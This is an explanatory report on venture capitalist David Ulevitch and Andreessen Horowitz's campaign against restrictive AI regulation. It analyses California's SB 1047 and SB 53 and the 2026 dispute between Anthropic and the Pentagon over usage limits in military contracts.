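# David Ulevitch, Andreessen Horowitz and the case against restrictive AI regulation

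## David Ulevitch, his firm and his record on AI

David Ulevitch is an American entrepreneur and a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He leads its American Dynamism practice, which invests in defence, public safety, manufacturing and other businesses that the firm sees as serving the US national interest. a16z is one of the most active opponents of laws that would restrict how companies develop artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 people at the firm have argued that such laws would hurt startups. They have also argued that those who warn of severe risks from AI exaggerate the danger and, knowingly or not, help large companies shut out rivals.

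Most of the firm's case against restrictive AI regulation comes from Ulevitch's colleagues, chiefly founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, partner Martin Casado, and the policy staff. Ulevitch himself has mostly said that governments should buy AI sooner and use it more.

### From internet security to venture capital

Ulevitch's first companies worked on the domain name system (DNS), the directory that translates website names into the numerical addresses of machines. He founded EveryDNS, a free service, and sold it to Dyn in 2010. His next company, OpenDNS, used DNS for security, since a service that answers a computer's lookups can also refuse to send it to a malicious site. Cisco, a network equipment maker, bought OpenDNS in 2015 for $635 million. Ulevitch then ran Cisco's security business, which had annual revenue of $2.4 billion and more than 5,000 staff, according to a16z's biography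 of him, *David Ulevitch*.

Ulevitch now works at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which is very large for a venture capital firm. Andreessen and Horowitz founded it in 2009. According to Horowitz's *New Funds, New Era* (2024), investors at the time assumed that only 15 companies a year would ever reach $100 million in revenue, so they kept their own firms small. a16z bet that software would spread into every industry and hired accordingly. It now has more than 600 people. It raised $7.2 billion in April 2024 and more than $15 billion in January 2026, according to *a16z Raises $1.1 Billion For The Machine Age Fund* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised on both fundraises.

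Ulevitch has said little about AI rules, probably in part because a firm of that size divides its subjects among its partners. In a talk with Horowitz before a Washington audience, which a16z released on 8 May 2026, he said his job was to "focus on American dynamism" and Casado's was infrastructure. (The transcript, StationLM's *Ben Horowitz on the Next Technology Era* (2026), has no speaker labels, but the line can only be his.) Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, portrayed Casado as stepping back from the debate over AI rules a few months after a16z had fought SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models.

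### American Dynamism

The practice takes its name from a 2022 essay by Katherine Boyle, another general partner, that called on startups to tackle the country's biggest problems. Ulevitch and Boyle (2025) recount in *From Thesis to Meme to Fund* that the phrase spread as a meme before it became a fund. It was controversial at first, when much of Silicon Valley kept its distance from the military. In its description of a later podcast, *Why Silicon Valley Turned Against Defense (And How We're Fixing It)* (2025), a16z recalls 15 years of hostility, including a revolt by Google employees over a Pentagon AI contract.

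a16z was making these investments before it called them American Dynamism. It led an early funding round for the drone maker Skydio in 2016 and first invested in Anduril, which builds autonomous weapons and other military systems, in 2019. Sourcery's *How Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, & David Ulevitch Started a16z's American Dynamism*, the notes to an interview with Ulevitch, dates the start of the effort to around 2020 and lists its fields as aerospace, defence, public safety, education, housing, supply chains, industrials and manufacturing. These fields are linked mostly by customer or purpose, since many of the companies sell to a government or make something the firm thinks the country can't safely import.

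American Dynamism got $600 million of the money that a16z raised in April 2024. In *Tech CEOs need to leave their 'God complex' behind*, an article for Semafor, Hoffman (2026) says Ulevitch runs a $1.776 billion fund, a sum she calls carefully chosen (1776 is the year of the Declaration of Independence). She treats it as a single fund, but Ulevitch said in the Washington talk that the practice was on its second, so the figure may cover both. Either way, the practice has about three times the money it announced in 2024, or more.

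### What Ulevitch and the firm stand to gain

Ulevitch has a direct interest in government purchasing. He led a16z's investments in Anduril, Skydio and Flock Safety, whose cameras read the licence plates of passing cars, and he sits on Flock Safety's board. These holdings would gain if public agencies bought more quickly from young companies. His testimony on this point is therefore that of a supplier, but that doesn't make the case for faster purchasing wrong, since a slow system wastes public money whoever complains about it.

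His interest in AI rules is harder to determine because it depends on the kind of rule. The firm's policy staff want the law to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone, as Perault and McCune (2025) argue in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. ("Little Tech" is a16z's name for startups.) But Flock Safety and Anduril make their money from uses of AI in policing and war, which people object to most readily. Hoffman reports that Flock Safety's partnership with Amazon's Ring doorbells collapsed after a Super Bowl advertisement alarmed people about surveillance. A strict law on uses could hurt Ulevitch's portfolio more than a law on training very large models, which would first affect a handful of laboratories.

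By contrast, on 28 August 2026 a16z announced the Machine Age Fund, which has $1.1 billion to invest in the hardware that AI runs on, from chips, memory and networking gear to data centres, robots and home appliances. The Next Web's *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI* notes that Ulevitch was one of five partners who signed the announcement, along with Horowitz, Casado, Raghu Raghuram and David George. a16z's announcement, *The Machine Age Fund*, says it is time to "open the throttle" on building out AI, and calls this "our social and national imperative". It credits Ulevitch and his colleague Erin Price-Wright with leading many of the firm's hardware and manufacturing investments.

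The partners justify the fund by pointing to a hardware shortage. They write that suppliers are used to growing by at most 20% to 30% a year, while meeting demand would require triple-digit growth. A rack of AI servers that once drew 5 to 10 kilowatts now draws 100 to 250, and they expect it to reach a megawatt within three years. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more* that a16z had already backed more than half a dozen companies in this area over two years, including Heron Power, which makes transformers for data centres, and Volta, which builds data centres. All of these investments do best if demand for computing keeps rising steeply. A law that slowed the training of new models would reduce that demand, though it would leave intact the large and growing business of running existing models. The fund therefore gives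 its backers an indirect reason to dislike limits on development.

a16z also spends heavily on politics. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, counts a $100 million super PAC (a political spending group) that the firm helped to launch, former partners in important government posts, and a successful push for an executive order against state AI laws. Johnston writes for The Midas Project, a critic of the firm, and his article is mainly an attack on 18 of its investments. But Horowitz is open about the general approach. Founders lack the power to get a meeting with the right people in Congress "to kind of help get the regulation correct", he told Ulevitch in Washington, and a16z can lend it to them: "power is sort of a feature of our offering".

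### What he has said about AI and government

Ulevitch made his most detailed remarks on the technology talk show TBPN on 14 May 2025. TBPN Digest's *David Ulevitch on American Dynamism* (2025) is a machine-made summary of them that conveys his points fairly well but is unreliable on his wording. He argued that the US Department of Defense knows it buys and manufactures too slowly and loses equipment faster than it expected. He therefore thought generals and civilian officials sincerely wanted to deal with startups. He expected resistance from the established contractors, who had enjoyed "a delicious steak lunch every day" for decades.

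He also described himself as probably the world's largest venture investor in public safety and named gaps that neither a16z nor Flock Safety would fill. One was emergency calls, where AI operators could sort callers so that human dispatchers get better information sooner. Another was air traffic control, with its 30-year-old radar infrastructure.

Ulevitch's most specific remarks on regulation itself were about nuclear power. A company that wants to build a reactor in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Ulevitch said that each time the designer changes the application, someone has to trace the change through hundreds of thousands of pages of rules, which can take three months and cost $10 million in consultants' fees. He said a language model tuned to those rules could find every affected provision in minutes, and the commission's reviewers could use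 the same tool. He concluded that the whole approval process should shrink dramatically.

The first half of this is plausible, because language models are good at searching large amounts of text for relevant passages. But he doesn't give enough support for the conclusion. Once the rules that a design change affects have been found, engineering analysis is still needed to show that the reactor meets them, and the regulator has to check that analysis and answer for the result. If those steps take up most of the time, faster searching won't shorten the whole process by much. Ulevitch also has a stake here, having invested in Radiant, which is developing one-megawatt reactors to replace diesel generators. He objected to the cost and delay of compliance, but in the summary he doesn't call for reactors to go without a licence.

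In the Sourcery interview, Ulevitch said that private capital now drives innovation in the country, with investors such as a16z funding research and development at their own risk and the government buying the finished product. He paired this with a "bake-off" model of procurement, in which rival suppliers compete with working products. The appeal for taxpayers is that investors bear the losses when a product fails. The approach works less well where the government is the only possible customer and nobody will build anything without a promise to buy. The interview notes do not cover this problem.

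Ulevitch came closer to discussing the politics of AI on two occasions in 2026. In the Semafor interview that March, which was mostly about a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, he said that he trusts a system in which elected leaders make laws under oversight. He also said that some places will accept licence-plate readers in exchange for less crime. Trusting elected leaders to make the laws is compatible with a strict AI law as well as a lax one. In the Washington talk, he called optimism about the future "a core value of the firm".

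Ulevitch has made no known public statement on SB 1047, licensing for AI models, or effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding for AI safety.

Some of the AI arguments that might be credited to Ulevitch were made by his colleagues. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* appears under the American Dynamism heading on a16z's website, but the speakers are Matt Perault and Collin McCune, who run the firm's AI policy and government affairs. In the Washington talk, Ulevitch asked what worries Horowitz at night. Horowitz replied that Americans are "very focused on the dangers of AI" and compared the technology to fire, which can burn down a village but also heats the house. Ulevitch's own recent posts for the firm deal with crime and welcome new colleagues, including a retired general. In the small print under its podcasts, a16z states that the views expressed are those of the individual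 speakers.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

In the debate his colleagues have joined, a frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time, and licensing means that a developer needs the government's approval before training or releasing a model. Opponents like to make licensing sound like a queue at the vehicle registration office. The investor David Sacks accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting such an office for AI (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). A duty to test a model or report accidents is also regulation, but it is licensing only if the developer has to wait for permission.

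When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can run or modify the model. Startups value this because they can build on a strong model without renting it from a larger company. Publishing the weights also makes a model almost impossible to recall, which is a problem for any rule that relies on the developer keeping control of it.

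Regulatory capture is the bending of regulation to serve the companies it is meant to restrain, often by keeping out competitors. Andreessen used the idea long before the argument over AI. His example in Andreessen (2014), *How 'Regulatory Capture' Benefits Incumbents… and Hurts Consumers*, was Utah's attempt to ban Zenefits, a startup that gave employers free personnel software and earned commissions on the insurance it sold them. He called it a classic case of "penalizing consumers to benefit incumbents", by which he meant older insurance brokers. a16z was an investor in Zenefits, and the charge of capture does tend to come from companies that a rule hurts, while the regulator considers the rule legitimate. Both can be right, since a rule can protect the public and the incumbents at once.

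Others besides a16z have applied the idea of regulatory capture to AI. Bill Gurley of the venture firm Benchmark gave a talk on it in September 2023, which Mollman (2023) covered in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*. The blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks the charge is false, states it clearly in Alexander (2026), *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*: if AI is dangerous, perhaps only a few large, well-connected companies can be trusted with it, and everyone else should be banned. In a16z's *The Precautionary Empire*, McCune says the firm built its political programme because of a version of the same worry.

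The charge is aimed at the AI safety movement, the researchers, groups and funders who work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. "Doomer" is a pejorative word for someone who thinks that AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The two labels overlap only partly. According to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, most people now called doomers first called themselves AI safety advocates, until people with smaller worries adopted that name too. Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the best ways to do good. Its members also give to causes such as global health, and many people who fear advanced AI have never belonged to it.

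## Licensing proposals and California's SB 1047

### The licensing proposals of 2023

Some of the first public calls for licensing came from large AI companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned a Senate hearing in May 2023 that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and proposed an agency to license the most capable models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that he supported licensing by an independent body, according to a Washington Post report that the Press Herald ran that November. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in an outline for a federal law in September 2023, but Congress never enacted it.

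President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and to share the results of their safety tests, but they didn't have to wait for approval. The figure was a compute threshold, the number of training operations above which a legal requirement applies.

Casado objected that even a duty to report would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. a16z sent Biden a protest letter whose signers included Andreessen, Horowitz, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, the programmer John Carmack and the heads of Replit, Mistral and Shopify. Ulevitch is not known to have signed it. In one sentence the signers claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, that nobody can fully see how a model reaches its conclusions. Carmack and Casado both later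 admitted that this claim was false.

Horowitz went further in an interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), calling parts of the order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", including its approach to open-source software. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the order itself, because on open weights Biden mainly ordered a public consultation, to which a16z submitted comments in March 2024. Horowitz's worry makes more sense as a prediction that reporting and consultation would lead to restrictions.

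### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, this meant any model trained with computing that exceeded 10^26 operations and would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

The bill set a separate test for companies that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, which means training it further on new data. Such a company became the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the two compute figures by regulation, but not the dollar figures, which rose only with inflation.

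The bill targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same would be guilty of a crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

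Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for the risk of critical harm, including from modified copies, and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted version of it. It also had to be able to shut the model down fully, which meant stopping the training and every copy under its control.

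Before release, the developer had to test the model, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After release, it had to send the state's Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance and report any safety incident within 72 hours. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

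The Attorney General could sue for violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would be $10 million and then $30 million, plus any damages. The whistleblower clause barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who told the state about violations or unreasonable risks. It also protected contractors and unpaid safety advisers, and it covered warnings about models too small to be covered by the rest of the bill.

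### From the June version to the August version

a16z began its public campaign against a harsher text. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* as it stood on 5 June 2024, a senior officer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury to a new Frontier Model Division. Further amendments followed on 18 June, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) sets out.

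| | June 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly statement | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement to the Attorney General, with no perjury clause |
| New state body | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | No division; a nine-member board that approves regulations |
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Fine-tuning test | 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost | The same, if the cost exceeds $10 million |
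| Shutdown | Covered models, plus derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Audits | From 2028, an accredited auditor's certificate before release | From 2026, a yearly audit and no certificate |

The committee and Wiener both denied that the bill created a "state-sponsored licensing regime". They were right about the August version, which let developers judge their own models without anyone's approval. Under the June version, developers would have had to wait for a certificate from a state-accredited auditor from 2028, which is close to a licence even though a private firm would have issued it.

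### Liability, perjury and relocation

Anjney Midha, then a general partner at a16z, made the firm's case to founders on 19 June. Wiener answered on 1 July with an open letter to a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, replied on 2 August.

Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, objected most strongly to making developers responsible for what other people do with their models. He said developers would have to prove that a model couldn't cause the listed harms, even after someone else had modified it. He compared this to holding car makers liable for every accident in a car its driver had modified.

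The bill's text doesn't support this. The June version required "reasonable assurance", which legislators defined as less than certainty, and the August version required reasonable care. A closer comparison would be a car maker that had taken reasonable care against foreseeable tampering. Such a company would usually not be liable.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied that people harmed by a model can already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, whatever the developer's size. He added that under SB 1047 the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe. This understated the bill's reach, since according to the committee's summary it also allowed a suit over an imminent threat or over harm well short of a catastrophe. Ramaswamy was right, in a16z's letter of 2 August, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that penalties tied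 to the cost of computing were a new kind of liability.

Y Combinator had claimed that the bill's perjury clause could send developers to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this a scare tactic because perjury means knowingly lying under oath, and he was right about the law. Ramaswamy conceded that perjury has to be wilful. His better objection was that officers would have to swear to estimates of harms that had never happened, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every danger imaginable. That would also make the reports less useful to the state. Legislators removed the clause in August.

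Midha also predicted that most startups would move to friendlier states or countries. Wiener answered that moving wouldn't help, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. Ramaswamy pointed out that the bill contained no such phrase, and neither did the final version. But the definition of a developer didn't require the company to be in California, so a company that left might still have been covered, and a court would have had to decide how far the law reached.

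### Thresholds that age

Midha argued that a fixed compute threshold would soon be obsolete. As algorithms improved and computing got cheaper, he said, smaller models would match 2024 models that used 10^26 operations, and the law would come to cover small developers as well as the technology giants.

His premises are sound, but they mostly support the opposite conclusion, that thresholds of this kind are more likely to miss dangerous models than to catch small companies. If a better algorithm lets a company build an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, the model falls below the threshold and the law doesn't apply. If computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, but a training run that costs them $40 million is below the law's $100 million threshold. Wiener defended the 10^26 figure as a clear way to exclude models that testers had already found incapable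 of critical harm, and noted that the state could change it from 2027.

Midha also said that nobody knew what counted towards the $100 million, and asked about salaries and data. But the June text already limited the total to computing costs, at average market prices.

In the August letter Ramaswamy wrote that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations and that their number would probably triple within a year. But he applied a threshold meant for fine-tuning a covered model to the whole training of ordinary models. He was more accurate in saying that some startups raise more than $100 million to train models. A startup that spent that much on a single model would have been covered, so Wiener oversimplified when he claimed that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups."

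### Open weights and a worked example

Midha predicted that legal risk would leave open-source AI research "completely crushed". The firm's most concrete objection was to the shutdown duty, because developers can't recall published weights. Wiener replied that the duty applied only to models the developer controlled. The 5 June text contained that limit, but the later June amendments kept it only for modified copies and other derivatives, and a16z could fairly take that wording literally. The final text restored the limit for covered models.

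Open weights posed a harder problem, because the developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would enable critical harm, and anyone with the weights can try to remove the safeguards. The requirement would have meant some extra testing for a harmless model, but it might have made it unlawful to publish the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Supporters would say the bill was meant to prevent such releases, but startups that build on open models would lose access to some of the strongest ones.

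If a startup spends $5 million fine-tuning an open-weight model that isn't a covered model, the bill imposes no obligations on anyone. According to Wiener, no publicly released model was a covered model in July 2024.

Suppose that a large laboratory trained the original with 2 × 10^26 operations, for $150 million. At the same price, the startup's $5 million buys about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the fine-tuning threshold. Its spending is also only half the $10 million minimum. The startup is therefore not a developer under the bill and does not need a protocol, audit, yearly statement or shutdown switch. It would become a developer only after spending $22.5 million at that price. The bill's duties fell on developers, and most people who modify a model would not have been developers, although Ramaswamy had warned that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would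 be subject to the law.

The laboratory owes all the duties under the bill. Before release, it has to consider what fine-tuning could do to its model, but it doesn't have to be able to shut down the startup's copy. If the copy later contributes to a disaster, the Attorney General can sue the laboratory for failing to take reasonable care and seek damages plus a penalty of up to $15 million for a first violation. The startup still faces ordinary tort and criminal law.

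The final text also appears to contain a drafting error. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, this excluded the startup's $5 million version, unless the startup had also combined it with other software. The laboratory could have argued that its duties towards derivatives didn't cover cheap modifications, which are the most common kind, though its duties for the original model would have remained.

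### Regulating use instead of development

Midha's alternative was "zero liability at the model layer", under which the law would punish people who misuse models but not restrict the models themselves. Ramaswamy added that federal law already bans biological weapons, weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks. The same principle underlies the firm's Little Tech agenda, which Perault and McCune defend by arguing that startups can't afford the compliance work that large companies can. In July 2026, the firm also signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which supports targeted rules against unlawful copying of closed models but opposes sweeping restrictions on the techniques involved.

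The principle works well for most harms. Prosecutors can charge a person who commits fraud with a language model under existing fraud law, without a new theory of what the developer should have foreseen. The same model helps far more people with ordinary work, and a rule on development burdens all of them.

Punishing malicious users works less well for the harms that SB 1047 covered. Punishment cannot undo mass casualties, and it may not deter an attacker who expects to die or who lives abroad. Where a model does damage on its own, there may be no malicious user to punish. Midha avoided this last problem by treating the danger as "largely science fiction". His principle therefore depends heavily on his view of the risk, and someone who thinks catastrophe is reasonably likely has good reason to want precautions before release.

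### The veto

The bill passed the Senate 29–9, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. That line-up is hard to reconcile with Midha's description of the bill as "blatant regulatory capture". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, also backed it.

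Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

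Newsom's first objection is nearly the opposite of a16z's complaint, because the firm feared that the law would spread to small developers and he feared that it would leave them out. His second resembles a16z's principle of regulating use. Newsom also wrote that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he shared the industry's concern about the bill's effects, and had said earlier that month that it could have a "chilling effect on the industry", CBS News reported.

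Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as TheZvi and supported the bill, thought Newsom had exaggerated its demands. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he wrote that most of the bill came down to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

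A few months later, Casado said that investors like him shouldn't drive the debate over AI rules, but a16z continued to take part in it.

### SB 53

Newsom recruited experts to propose something better when he vetoed the bill. They included the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, as KQED noted. Their working group reported in June 2025. Wiener turned its recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

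The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but puts most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report their risk assessments when they release a model. Every developer above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose work concerns such incidents.

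SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audit and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also drops SB 1047's requirement that cloud providers check which customers might be training a covered model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with $10 million under SB 1047 for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train. On the most natural reading, the startup in the example above has no obligations under SB 53 either, because the bill covers only developers that have themselves used more than 10^26 operations.

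Resistance softened mainly because of these cuts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and lists changes made to meet objections, such as a higher revenue threshold and the removal of audits planned for 2030. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had opposed SB 1047, said they would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. The Chamber of Progress opposed both bills. Anthropic moved from cautious support to support. Senator Scott Wiener's office publicised the reactions of AI researchers and startup founders.

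Newsom's change of position is the most striking, because his main written objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53. The new law leaves out small models too, and legislators acknowledged in its findings that such models might need further legislation if they became dangerous. He probably found this gap easier to accept in a law that mostly requires disclosure. The revenue test addresses much of a16z's complaint about startups, but the law still regulates developers by how much computing they use, which Midha had said no law should do.

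## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

In early 2026, Anthropic and its customer, the Pentagon, fought over limits that Anthropic had written into its own contracts. No law required these limits, whereas SB 1047 and SB 53 were a legislature's attempts to bind AI companies. The dispute prompted Ulevitch's fullest known comment on who should decide how AI is used.

### The contract and the two exclusions

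US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Three other AI companies got contracts of the same size, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

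Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't see what the military typed into the model and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

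In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

### The deadline and the designation

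Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that his other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its contractors. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since a company can't easily be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

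Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He also told every company that does business with the military to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

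OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that soon leaked. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that some users uninstalled ChatGPT in protest, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from Google, xAI and six other technology companies on its classified systems.

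Talks with Anthropic continued after the announcement. Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract, but they never reached a deal.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth's department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the designation under one statute on 26 March, and on 27 August struck down both that designation and Hegseth's order to contractors.

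The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, and concerned a 2018 law on procurement security. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation under that law while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk.

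Both rulings stand for now because they concern separate designations. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but it can't forbid its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials had nearly finished the move by September.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured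 the executive.

### What Ulevitch said

Semafor published its interview with Ulevitch on 17 March, two weeks after the formal designation and before either court had ruled. Speaking about Amodei's fight with the Pentagon, Ulevitch told Hoffman, "I can't even personally imagine ever putting myself in that situation." He said he didn't want to be "the person they call" to ask whether the military could "hit the enter button on this command", and added that he didn't "have a God complex".

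Michael had already accused Amodei of having a "God complex" in February, according to *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (Lazarus, 2026).

Ulevitch expected the different approaches of Anthropic and OpenAI to act as a "sorting algorithm" for employees. He said some people think that "we elect leaders, leaders make laws, there's lots of oversight", and so want those who serve the country to have "the best capabilities". He attributed this view to "other people", but it fits his other remarks and can reasonably be read as his own.

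So far, employees have not always moved to companies that share their views. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They evidently disagreed with the government without changing jobs.

Ulevitch did not set his argument out in steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, elected leaders decide how the military uses its tools, within the law and under oversight.
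2. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses takes part of that decision for itself.
3. Voters can't remove the supplier's executives.
4. So a company that sells to the military should leave all lawful uses to the government.

This conclusion would also suit an investor in weapons and surveillance companies, but it deserves an answer on its merits. Most people would agree that executives shouldn't run military operations, but it is much less clear that a supplier takes over the government's decision whenever it refuses to sell a product for some purpose.

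### Agreed limits and case-by-case approval

In Ulevitch's imagined phone call, the supplier approves individual commands as they arise, so it could stop a mission halfway through. A limit in a contract is different because the government can read it before signing, and can refuse it and buy from someone else. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's two exclusions for two years, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

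Ulevitch's position has some merit. Contract terms need interpretation, and an officer who can't tell whether a particular search counts as mass surveillance may still have to call Anthropic. The freedom to buy elsewhere also means little if nobody else sells a comparable product. Michael recalled a "whoa moment" when defence leaders saw how indispensable Anthropic had become (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). That was a good reason to find more suppliers, which the Pentagon did within about two months.

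The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic ever sought case-by-case approval. In a memo of 2 March justifying the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said in a court declaration that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two exclusions. Amodei had said in February that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

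The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Even if Michael's account is accurate, it describes a way of relaxing a ban, and Anthropic would have had no say over operations outside the two excluded uses. Still, a commander could reasonably dislike having to telephone a company during a crisis, and Ulevitch's objection applies to that offer, if Anthropic made it.

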